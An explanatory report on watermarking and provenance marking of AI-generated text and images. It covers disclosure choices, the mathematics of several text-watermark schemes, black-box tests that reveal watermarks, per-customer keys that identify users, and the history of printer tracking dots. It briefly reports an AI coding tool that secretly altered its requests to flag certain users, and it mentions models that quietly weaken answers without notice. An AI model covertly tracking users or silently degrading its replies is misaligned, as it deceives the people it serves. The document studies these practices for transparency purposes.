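# Announced and Secret Marking of AI Output, and Its Effect on User Trust

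## What is a provenance mark, and when is it disclosed?

A provenance mark is any signal, attached to content or built into it, that lets someone check where the content came from. *Digital Watermarking and Steganography* (Cox et al., 2008) traces paper watermarks to Italy in about 1282, and by the eighteenth century papermakers in Europe and America were using them as trademarks. Developers of generative AI now mark their output because people often cannot tell it from human work and because European Union rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require it (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). They must also decide how much to tell users about the marks.

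A company may disclose one mark and not another. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its Claude models would leave a pattern in their choice of words that no reader could notice. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, learned of a different mark only because an independent developer had taken the tool apart earlier that summer. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026), the tool signaled certain time zones and server addresses by altering a line of text in the requests it sent. That change doesn't show in ordinary reading either.

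### The basic terms

A watermark is a provenance mark built into the content itself. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, defines watermarks by this feature, with the information carried in the pixels, sounds or words rather than in a separate channel. An image generator might set the last binary digit of certain pixels by a fixed rule, which changes their colour too little for anyone to see. A language model can leave a pattern in its choices between equally good words, and the pattern remains when someone copies and pastes the text.

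Provenance metadata is stored in the same file as the content. The most widely used form is the Content Credential, which follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that includes Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, defines it as "tamper-evident metadata". When Claude makes a PNG image, for example, it attaches a signed note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The signature exposes tampering with the note, but the note can still be lost, as it is when someone takes a screenshot of the image. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) that free-form text has nowhere to put such a note. A machine-readable mark therefore has to be in the words themselves to remain when a paragraph is copied into an email.

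A content fingerprint adds nothing to the content it identifies. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* contrasts watermarks, "actively inserted" into content, with fingerprints, "passively computed" from it. A developer reduces each finished picture to a short descriptor, stores that descriptor, and later compares it with one computed from a picture of unknown origin. An image service could use this method to recognise its own picture after a social network had stripped the metadata. Because fingerprinting does not change the picture, a user cannot tell by inspecting it whether the developer keeps its fingerprint.

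The word "fingerprint" has other meanings in the literature, which causes confusion. *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) uses it for a kind of watermark, a hidden serial number that identifies which customer leaked a copy. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), which does not represent the organisation's official view, says the tool "fingerprints users", where the word means profiling a person's computer.

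A visible label is a notice that people can see or read. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, gives the example of the five coloured squares at the bottom of pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and counts such labels as the simplest watermarks. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, distinguish labels from watermarks, because a platform may print "AI-generated" beside a post based on a watermark or for some other reason. Their usage is more helpful for discussing disclosure, since people can tell that output is labelled by looking at it, but have to be told about a watermark.

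Three further terms describe how a watermark operates. The key is the secret value that determines its pattern; two companies can use the same published method and still produce different patterns, because each has its own key. Petitcolas and colleagues write the embedding step as

I × K × M → Ĩ

where I is the original image, K the key, M the message and Ĩ the marked image. The detector is the tool that tests content for the mark. It takes a possibly altered copy, Ĩ′, together with the key, and returns either the message or a measure of confidence that the mark is present. A school that ran an essay through Claude's detector would learn whether the essay carried Claude's mark, and nothing about other models. Commercial "AI detection" software is a different kind of tool. It has no key, and looks instead for the stylistic habits of machine writing.

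The payload is the message M, such as a model's version number or a user's account number. *Introduction to watermarking and steganography* (Pak, 2018) states that a payload of N bits allows 2^N + 1 detector results, one for each possible message and one for "no mark". When N = 0, the only results are present and absent. Engineers call this a zero-bit mark. The published version of SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's watermark follows, is a zero-bit mark.

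### Imperceptible and covert

A mark is imperceptible if a reader, viewer or listener can't notice it, and covert if the developer hasn't told the people whose output or requests bear the mark about it. An imperceptible mark is not covert if the developer has disclosed it to them. Ordinary language blurs this distinction, and Cox and colleagues observe that even in the technical field "hiding" can mean either making information imperceptible or keeping its existence secret.

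Cox and colleagues give an example of each sense. The Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg put invisible watermarks in the pictures on its website and announced them at the bottom of every page, because people who know about the mark may decide not to copy the pictures. The other example is a story about Margaret Thatcher. When confidential cabinet papers were appearing in newspapers in 1981, she supposedly gave each minister a copy with its own spacing between the words, so that a leaked page would identify the leaker. The plan depended on the ministers not knowing about the spacing. Cox and colleagues report the story as rumour, so it is better used as an illustration than as history. Pak's lecture, which borrows their examples, omits that it is a rumour.

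Conflicting official definitions add to the confusion. The textbook by Cox and colleagues calls a watermark overt if people know it exists and covert if they don't. NIST's report calls it overt if people can perceive it directly and covert if detecting it takes a machine. Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic has announced but readers can't see, is therefore overt by the textbook's definition and covert by NIST's, even though the facts aren't in dispute. Press coverage has the same problem. Android Authority's report on Anthropic's announcement used the phrases "invisible watermarks" and "hidden signal", which fairly describe what a reader sees but are easy to mistake for an accusation of secrecy.

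People can also suspect secret marking when they find something invisible in a text. In 2025 users found invisible Unicode characters in text from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and some suspected a covert mark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training. If that explanation is right, the characters were imperceptible but were not a provenance mark.

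A mark can also be disclosed to some people and, in practice, covert to others. A company that builds Claude into its own product may have read about the mark in Anthropic's documentation, while the people using that product have never heard of the documentation.

### Seven things a developer can disclose

Most real cases fall somewhere between a full explanation and silence. A developer can tell users, or decline to tell them, seven separate things.

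The most basic is that a mark exists. A bare announcement does a good deal, because it allows people to ask everything else.

A developer can also disclose how a mark works without revealing the key. Petitcolas and colleagues recommend this, following the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who advised designers to assume that an opponent knows the system and to let its security rest on the key alone. A developer may disclose only part of the method. Anthropic named the technique behind Claude's watermark, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know which configuration Anthropic uses or how strongly it applies the watermark.

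Users will usually care more about what the mark carries. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a passage of 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) carried a 36-bit payload that the detector recovered almost perfectly. Thirty-six bits can express about 69 billion different numbers, several for every person alive. A statement that the text contains no user data is not quite enough, because, as Nemecek and colleagues describe, an operator could give each customer a separate key and see which key matches a given text. The operator could then identify the customer even with an empty payload. A full account of what the mark carries therefore has to cover how the developer assigns its keys.

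It is hard to say exactly which outputs carry the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that mark their output and warns that six of them may not mark text reliably if a programmer changes the settings that control randomness. But no developer has published how predictable a word must be to go unmarked, or how much of its output is that predictable. This omission may matter more than the list to someone who mostly generates code, where the next word is often forced.

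Marks also differ in who can read them. NIST calls a watermarking scheme public if everything needed to detect the mark is openly available, and private if only a privileged group can detect it. One company may use both. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but access to the text detector is limited to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. A single mark can also have public and private parts. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* describes a scheme that combines a public payload with a private one for authorised verifiers. A developer using it could truthfully announce that anyone can read the mark without disclosing that it contains a second message.

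A developer can also say whether users may decline the mark. Users who are told they cannot decline it can take their work elsewhere. Claude's users cannot switch off the text watermark.

Finally, disclosures differ in when users see them. The Hermitage's message appeared on the same page as the pictures, so visitors saw it when they might have copied one. A help-centre article mainly reaches people who already suspect there is something to look up.

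Two invented products show how these disclosures can come apart. Wordmill writes text and Paintbarn makes pictures.

| What users can learn | Wordmill | Paintbarn |
|---|---|---|
| That a mark exists | Yes | Yes |
| How it works | The published method, but not the settings | Nothing |
| What it carries | No payload, and one key for all customers | Nothing (it carries the user's account number) |
| Which outputs bear it | Passages over 200 tokens from the two newest models | Nothing |
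| Who can read it | The company and approved researchers | Nothing |
| Whether they can decline it | They cannot | They can, with a switch in the settings |
| When notice comes | Only in a help-centre article | Beside each picture as it appears |

Paintbarn shows users a notice while they work and lets them turn the mark off, but it doesn't tell them that the mark contains their account number. A user who leaves the mark on therefore sends that number out with every picture. Wordmill gives worse notice and no choice, but it conceals nothing comparable. Counting the rows on which each company is forthcoming would not settle which has treated its users better, because some omissions matter far more than others.

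### Marks on requests and changes to answers

The examples so far concern marks on a model's output, which stay with the content and let later readers learn something about its origin. A mark can also be placed on the requests that a user's software sends to the developer. Programs such as Claude Code add text around the user's words before sending them, and the altered line that came to light in 2026 was in that added text. Such a mark gives the developer information about the user, not the content. All seven disclosures still apply, though the answer to "who can read it?" will often be the developer alone.

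A developer can also change what the model answers, for instance by having it reply more vaguely to questions the developer considers dangerous, with no sign that anything is missing. An invisible safeguard like this is not a provenance mark, because it has no key, payload or detector and records nothing about origin. It does raise the same question of secrecy, since users may not know that the restriction exists, which answers it affects or whether they can avoid it. The timing of the notice matters even more than it does for a mark. Learning months later that an essay carried a watermark doesn't change the essay, but a user may already have acted on advice before learning that the model had quietly weakened it.

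## How does a text watermark work, and could outsiders find a secret one?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. To watermark the text, a developer controls that randomness so that it leaves a pattern readers don't notice but a detector with the key can measure. Outsiders could find some of these patterns by spending a few dollars on ordinary questions to the model. For one design, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical test would reveal the mark without the key.

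### Choosing the next word

Suppose a model is writing a weather report and has written "Tomorrow will be". It gives a raw score, called a logit, to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, many of which are whole words. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens. The result might be 40% for "cold", 30% for "mild", 20% for "wet" and a tiny amount for each other token. The software then draws a random number, uses it to pick a token in proportion to these probabilities, and adds that token to the text. The whole process repeats on the longer text until the software picks a special token that ends the answer.

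A developer can add a watermark at two points in this procedure. The developer can alter the probabilities before the draw, so that some words come up more often, or leave the probabilities alone and replace the random number with one calculated from the key. Nemecek and colleagues sort the published designs by this difference, and report that the literature calls the first group distortion-based and the second distortion-free.

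### Green lists

The best-known design that alters the probabilities comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new word, the software does the following:

1. It turns the previous word into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input, and combines that number with the key to seed a random number generator.
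2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws a word as usual.

The effect is larger when the model has several likely words to choose from. If two words are equally likely, only one of them is green, and δ is 2, the green word's chance rises from 50% to about 88%. But if the previous word is "Barack" and the model gives "Obama" a 99% chance, that chance falls only to about 93%, even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a stricter version that banned red words outright, which could have made "Obama" impossible. Because the lists change with the previous word, "cold" may be green after "be" and red after "very", so the text doesn't consistently favour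 particular words that a reader could notice.

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green words, and compares the count with what chance would produce. A person who doesn't know the key picks green words with probability γ, so a text of n words should contain about γn of them, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). If G is the number of green words, the score is

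z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If a text of that length contains 125, then z = 25 / 7.07 ≈ 3.5. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 5,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. At 200 words, that threshold requires 129 green words, so their detector would not flag this text.

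Real watermarked text can give a stronger signal than this example. The team generated about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few plausible next tokens, often because it was repeating memorised text.

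Repetition can make the detector mistake human writing for watermarked text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person's article that repeats the full name fifty times contains at least fifty green words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Keyed randomness

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was spending a year at OpenAI, found a way to watermark text without changing the probabilities. His scheme replaces some of the randomness in the draw with the output of a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its key. Aaronson discussed the work in an interview with Filan (2023) and later said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he had proposed it before ChatGPT's release.

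The rule is short. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, describe it as follows. The software hashes the last few words with the key to give every possible next word i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If pᵢ is the model's probability for that word, the software chooses the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose "cold" has probability 0.7 and "mild" has 0.3. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, their values are about 0.37 and 0.18, so "cold" is chosen. If the number for "mild" were 0.9 instead, its value would be about 0.70 and it would be chosen. An unlikely word needs a number close to 1 to be chosen.

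This rule selects each word exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. Choosing the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. When rᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, this value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, each happens first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to one, so word i is chosen with probability pᵢ. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers rᵢ for each position and checks whether those for the words in the text are unusually high.

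The same preceding words always produce the same numbers, so a model in the same situation makes the same choice, where ordinary sampling might have chosen differently. This is a weakness because someone who sends one prompt many times may notice that the answers are too alike.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's method, which Claude's watermark follows, chooses each word through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same word can be drawn several times, so "cold" might take four places, "mild" three and "wet" one. A hash of the key and the last four words gives each distinct word a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the software pairs the candidates at random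 and keeps the higher scorer in each pair, breaking ties by chance. The winner of the third round becomes the next word.

The detector averages these scores over all words and rounds. For a text of T words and a tournament of m rounds,

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

where gₗ is the score for round l, xₜ is the word at position t, and rₜ is the seed from the hash. Text that owes nothing to the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average more. In most of their experiments Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would have more than a billion entrants, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all.

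The number of candidates in each match determines whether the tournament changes the word probabilities. With two, each is equally likely to have the better score, so the probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible seeds. With three, they can change, because two candidates may be the same word and share one score. If "cold", "cold" and "mild" compete, a random pick would choose "mild" one time in three, but "mild" wins the match five times in twelve. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate version non-distortionary and versions with larger matches distortionary. The distortionary version gives a stronger signal but somewhat reduces quality.

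The green list therefore changes the word distribution, Aaronson's scheme changes only the source of randomness, and SynthID-Text can do either. For Gemini, Google chose the non-distortionary setting, which changes only the source of randomness. This setting guarantees an unchanged word distribution for any single response, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety among responses.

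### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

In the worked example, 62.5% of the words were green. If that share stays the same, the formula reduces to z = 0.25√n, so a text must be four times as long to double its score.

| Words | Score z at 62.5% green | How often unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | About 1 in 26 |
| 100 | 2.5 | About 1 in 160 |
| 200 | 3.5 | About 1 in 5,000 |
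| 500 | 5.6 | About 1 in 90 million |

A school that flagged every 50-word answer scoring 1.8 or higher would falsely accuse one in 26 honest students. Improving the detector can't fully solve this, because 50 word choices provide limited evidence.

Predictability has a similar effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard loop in the C programming language. After the first few tokens of either, a person and a model would continue the same way, and a watermark that forced a different continuation would spoil the sentence or break the program. In a SynthID-Text tournament, a word with a probability near 100% takes every place in the draw and wins whatever its scores are. Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in choosing a word, and is roughly the number of random bits needed to make the choice. An even choice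 between two words has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none.

If half the words in a text are forced, those words are green only as often as chance would make them, so the excess of green words halves. The text must then be four times as long to reach the same score. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source SynthID-Text on code and found that detection was close to guesswork. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow those choices further. A better model may therefore be harder to mark.

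Low entropy, or predictability, in the text limits secret marks as much as announced ones. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) lists some entropy as a requirement for any mark that is both undetectable and robust. A one-word answer to a factual question, for example, has almost no room for a hidden signal.

### Separate keys for separate customers

A company can tell which customer generated a text, even if the watermark's payload is empty, by giving each customer a separate key and checking which key matches. With green lists, each customer has a different set of green words, and the software adds nothing to the text.

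A company that searches many customers' keys has to guard against chance matches. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of z = 4, a search through a million keys would match about 30 wrong customers per text. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 1%, the company can allow each key a chance of only 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million, which requires z ≈ 5.6. At the signal strength of the worked example, the text must contain about (5.6 / 0.25)² ≈ 500 words, roughly a page. A billion keys would require z ≈ 6.7 and about 720 words, so having many other customers does little to protect any one of them from being identified. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any deployment.

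*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested the idea on a small scale with nine text watermarks, including green lists and SynthID-Text, and three image watermarks, all zero-bit. Up to 16 simulated customers each received their own key, and all used the same prompts so that subject matter could not reveal who they were. With every method, someone holding the keys identified the right customer for at least 96% of outputs. However, the experiment allowed each key a 1% false-match rate, which would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search through a million keys. The experiment confirms that separate keys identify people, but the amount of text a large service would need to do this still has to be estimated with arithmetic like that above.

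The company already knows who asked for what, because it logs every request. But Aremu and colleagues point out that the logs stay with the company, while the mark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it. An authority that received the keys for one investigation could keep using them to recognise the same customer's later writing without asking the company again. This difference matters only if the company keeps the same keys for a long time and lets others use them.

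### Watermarks that no practical test can find

Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, described below, exploit regularities that a watermark leaves in a model's answers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proved that a watermark need not leave any that an outsider could use. They define undetectability with an imaginary examiner, a program D that can put any questions it likes to a system and choose each question in light of earlier answers. The system is either the original model or the watermarked one, and D also has the original for comparison. D outputs 1 if it judges the system to be watermarked. The scheme is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible amount of time,

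|Pr(D outputs 1 with the original) − Pr(D outputs 1 with the watermarked model)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which in practice sets the length of the key. The term negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ, so D does almost no better than guessing.

Their theorem is that such a watermark exists for any language model, under the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). The key must also stay secret, and the examiner must have realistic computing power. The detector works only if an answer of length L has enough entropy, on the order of λ√L bits. Unmarked text has only a negligible chance of triggering it.

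Christ and colleagues' construction resembles Aaronson's but avoids repeated numbers. It rewrites every token as a string of binary digits; GPT-4's 100,277 tokens need about 17 digits each. The software generates the start of every answer with true randomness and keeps a running total of the entropy used. When the total reaches the threshold λ, the text written so far becomes a seed unique to that answer. For each later digit, the software calculates a number u between 0 and 1 from the key, the seed and the digit's position, and writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1.

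Two answers are very unlikely to have the same opening, so the examiner is very unlikely to see the numbers repeat, even after asking one question thousands of times. A predictable answer never reaches the threshold, so it is left unmarked. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible place. For each one, it recalculates the values of u and adds up ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) for every 0. The sum averages 1 per digit for unmarked text and 1 + ln 2 × H for marked text, where H is the entropy of the digit in bits. The marked average is about 1.69 for a digit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1.06 for one that was 99% certain.

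Christ and colleagues wanted this guarantee mainly to protect quality. If no feasible test can tell the two systems apart, no user can find the watermarked one worse. They point out that a developer could even publish the key, which would let anyone detect the mark without making the text worse. If the developer says nothing, users cannot discover the mark by studying the model's answers, but they could still learn of it in other ways, such as from a leaked document or a former employee.

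Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, extended the method to carry a payload. Zamir had the open model Llama 2 write an email asking a professor for an easier exam, of the kind a student might send anonymously, and encoded the user's initials, "OZ", in part of the text. The payload could also be the time or the prompt, and nobody could feasibly detect it without the key. Its maximum size grows in proportion to the length of the answer, again provided that the answer has enough entropy. As it writes, the software can check what a decoder would read so far and correct errors with the words that follow. Zamir acknowledges that the scheme is not very robust to later edits.

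These results show what is possible, but no company is known to use such a scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues judged in 2024 that the design by Christ and colleagues was not yet practical, mainly because it generated text slowly. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) still presents two separate constructions, one efficient enough to use and another with a formal proof of undetectability. But when Aremu and colleagues tested nine text watermarks, an open-source implementation of Christ and colleagues' design identified customers as reliably as the others once each customer had a separate key. Whoever holds the keys may therefore still be able to identify a customer, even if outsiders cannot detect the mark.

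### Testing a model with ordinary questions

Watermarks without such a proof are much easier to find. Gloaguen and colleagues developed tests for them that need only the text of a model's answers.

To test for green lists, they asked the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. They put a row of repeated digits just before the gap, then varied the digits and the opening of the sentence separately. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but the preference should hardly depend on whether the digits are 3s or 7s. In a model with a green list, the digits determine which fruits are green, so the model's preference changes with the digits and stays the same when only the opening changes. The test took about 8,000 short answers and cost less than $3 at late-2024 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

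Another family of watermarks draws its random numbers from a fixed secret list and starts at a random place in the list each time. Such a model can give only as many different answers to a prompt as the list has starting places. If there are N places, the expected number of different answers to n identical requests is

R(n) = N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

With 256 places, 1,000 requests for a story would produce about 251 different stories, while an unmarked model would produce close to 1,000. With 2,048 places, there would be about 790. This test cost about 30 cents. A third test was for schemes that suspend the mark when the same few words recur. It compared the model's choices in fresh and repeated contexts and cost about 10 cents.

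Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models. In their main results, the typical run was positive only when the model carried the kind of watermark it tested for. The green-list test also found SynthID-Text on Google's open Gemma-7B model, although Google had designed the tournament independently. Turning the watermark off for every second request did not reliably hide it.

The team then tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark in any of them, though a new design could escape all three tests. A later test of the Gemini 1.5 Flash API also found nothing, which agreed with Google's account of where it used SynthID-Text. The researchers did not test the consumer website, where Google said the watermark was present, because that would have meant collecting answers by hand.

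They also tried to make a watermark harder to find by applying Aaronson's scheme only where the preceding words had enough entropy, an idea from Christ and colleagues. As they raised the entropy requirement, their own test, which worked without the key, weakened faster than the detector that had it. A developer could therefore gain some secrecy by accepting a fainter mark. The experiments suggest that a company secretly using one of the popular designs would run a serious risk of discovery by anyone with a few dollars and some knowledge of statistics, though a slower or fainter design might go undiscovered.

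The fruit test can show an outsider that a model has a green list, but it doesn't let them check whether an essay of unknown origin carries the watermark.

### Linking texts without the key

Aremu and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no keys or detector, only a collection of texts from known sources, could recognise a particular customer's texts. They gave each of 16 simulated customers a different green-list key and trained a small language model, BERT, to tell their outputs apart. With 100 examples per customer, it identified the source of a new text 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 4,000 examples per customer, it reached 73%. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when all the customers shared a key or the text had no watermark, so the classifier was relying on differences between the keys rather than subject or style.

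Few individuals publish 4,000 pieces of model-written text under their own names, though a busy company account might. The green list in this experiment also depended on only one preceding word, and the team did not test whether longer contexts would make the pattern harder to learn. In a separate trial, the classifier searched for one customer's texts. It found all 100 but also flagged 48 of 1,500 texts from other people, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If one text in 1,000 came from the person sought, the classifier would produce about 32 false matches for every true one. A match could give an investigator a lead, but it would be poor evidence that the text came from that person.

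Aremu and colleagues did not try this attack on undetectable watermarks, but they expect those watermarks to resist it. A design that resists outsiders would also keep customers from finding out whether they have separate keys.

Customers may be better able to tell whether they have separate keys when the watermark uses green lists. Nemecek and colleagues' claim that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones seems too strong for this design. The classifier succeeded only with separate keys, so its success is a sign that the keys differ. Two customers could also ask a model the same fruit questions and compare which fruits it favours after which digits. Neither team compared accounts on a commercial service in this way. Such a comparison would miss a company that gave special keys only to a few people it wanted to follow, and ruling that out would take an audit.

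### The unusual spaces in ChatGPT's text

The invisible characters behind the ChatGPT scare of 2025 are much easier to find than a statistical pattern. They include unusual Unicode spaces, which look like ordinary blanks on the screen but have different codes, so a program that lists the characters in a text exposes them at once. The suspicion that they were a watermark had some basis, since Dathathri and colleagues mention special Unicode characters as a known way to watermark a finished text. OpenAI's explanation, that they were a by-product of training, is also plausible, because published documents contain such spaces and a model can reproduce them.

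The characters alone could not settle which explanation was right. A rule behind their positions, or a difference in the characters when several users received the same answer, would have been evidence of a watermark. OpenAI's text could still have been watermarked without these characters, because a green list, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text all work with ordinary words and spaces. When Anthropic announced its watermark a year later, it said that it inserted no hidden characters, and users who inspected Claude's watermarked text found nothing to contradict this.

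## What happened when printers, recordings and cameras carried hidden information?

Colour laser printers put a hidden code on people's pages for years before most owners heard of it. After magazines reported the practice, volunteers broke one version of the code in less than a year. Other companies have recognised recordings and television programmes without marking them, and camera makers now advertise a signed record of where a photograph came from. These cases give good evidence of how hidden information comes to light and what a fine or a recall can cost, but poor evidence about trust, because almost nobody measured it.

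### Yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers print tiny yellow dots, about a tenth of a millimetre across, that are not part of the document. Readers don't notice them because yellow is hard to see on white paper, but the dots look dark under blue light. The printer repeats the pattern many times across the sheet, so part of a page can be enough to read it.

Xerox and Canon developed the technique in the mid-1980s. Xerox wanted to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to forge banknotes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, says in *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* that US officials persuaded some manufacturers to put identifying information on every page. Both accounts may be true, since a company worried about forgery had its own reasons to agree.

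The code on Xerox's DocuColor printers is a grid of 15 columns and eight rows. In each column, the lower seven places stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the printer puts dots in the places that add up to the number it is recording. For a page printed at 14:37, the minutes column has dots at 32, 4 and 1, and the hours column has dots at 8, 4 and 2. The printer adds a dot in the top place whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so June, which needs only 4 and 2, gets a third. If a crease hides one dot, the count becomes even, and anyone reading the grid can tell that something is wrong. Another column checks the rows in the same way. The rest of the grid includes the day, the month, the year and the printer's serial number, which takes up four columns with two digits in each.

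The serial number identifies only the machine, but finding the person who used it can be easy. A 2005 report by the law firm Pinsent Masons includes the remark that "we could trace the delivery address". If fifty people share an office printer, comparing the time on the page with the print server's log could narrow the search to one of them.

Printer buyers had little chance of learning any of this. A Xerox patent publicly described using yellow dots to identify the source of a page, but people don't read patents before they buy a printer. Wider awareness began in October 2004, when Dutch authorities used the codes to pursue counterfeiters. On 22 November the magazine PC World reported, in a passage that EFF quotes, that several companies "quietly encode the serial number and the manufacturing code" on every document. *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers* (Musgrove, 2005)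 reports that a senior Xerox researcher had told the magazine that the dots held information useful to the police.

EFF then asked its supporters to print test pages and send them in. Seth Schoen of EFF, an intern and two volunteers compared the arrangements of dots and worked out how to read them. Dots that stay the same on every page from one machine probably identify the machine, while dots that change from minute to minute probably record the time. In October 2005 EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced the result and offered a free program that would decode anyone's DocuColor pages. Schoen said the team had broken only this code but believed that other manufacturers' printers carried the same kind of information.

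Xerox had earlier admitted providing the dots to the government, but had indicated that only the Secret Service, the American agency that investigates counterfeiting, could read them. That assurance failed because the DocuColor code has a payload but no key. The code was protected only as long as outsiders did not know its layout, and Kerckhoffs advised designers not to rely on that kind of secrecy. Once outsiders knew the layout, they could read the dots from every printer of that type.

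The Secret Service said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting. But police could use the same dots to trace a protest leaflet to the printer that produced it. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, told Fox News that "this technology makes it easier for governments to find dissenters".

Thirteen years later the practice was still common. Timo Richter and Stephan Escher of the Technical University of Dresden collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found types of pattern that nobody had described before. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) states that almost all colour laser prints carry dots. The 18 manufacturers in the sample did not necessarily all mark pages, though. Part of the sample came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so the figures can't show what share of printers in use in 2018 had them. Newspapers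 had reported on the dots by then, but the university's German announcement, *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier?* (2018), states that no manual mentions them.

The best-known story about the dots is also the least certain. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, printed a top-secret report on Russian cyberattacks against American election infrastructure and sent it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept published a scan with legible dots, and outside researchers soon read a serial number and a time from them. According to the security company Sophos, Richter and Escher cited the case as an example of what happens when governments and companies use the dots to invade people's privacy.

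The FBI's affidavit for the arrest describes a different way of identifying Winner. The Intercept had shown the government a copy of the report before publishing it. Creases in that copy suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. An internal audit found that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with The Intercept from a work computer. The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, and the FBI made the arrest two days before the scan appeared, so the outside researchers' reading of the dots played no part in it. Investigators had little need to read the dots on their own copy once they had six names, though they could have, and whether they did is not publicly known.

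No one measured whether the discovery of the dots changed what people thought of Xerox or other manufacturers. Even if someone had collected sales figures, they would be a weak substitute. If almost every colour laser printer marks its pages, customers who object have no obvious rival to buy from, so they may keep buying printers they disapprove of.

### Recognising a recording that carries no mark

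A company that wants to recognise a song, a football broadcast or a film can use a content fingerprint instead of a mark. Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes the method behind Shazam, the service that names a song after hearing a few seconds of it through a phone. The software turns each song into a spectrogram, a graph of how strong every frequency is at every moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them. A loud note tends to remain a peak even when people are talking over it or the phone has compressed the sound. The software then pairs each peak with several later ones and records three numbers for every pair:

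(f₁, f₂, t₂ − t₁)

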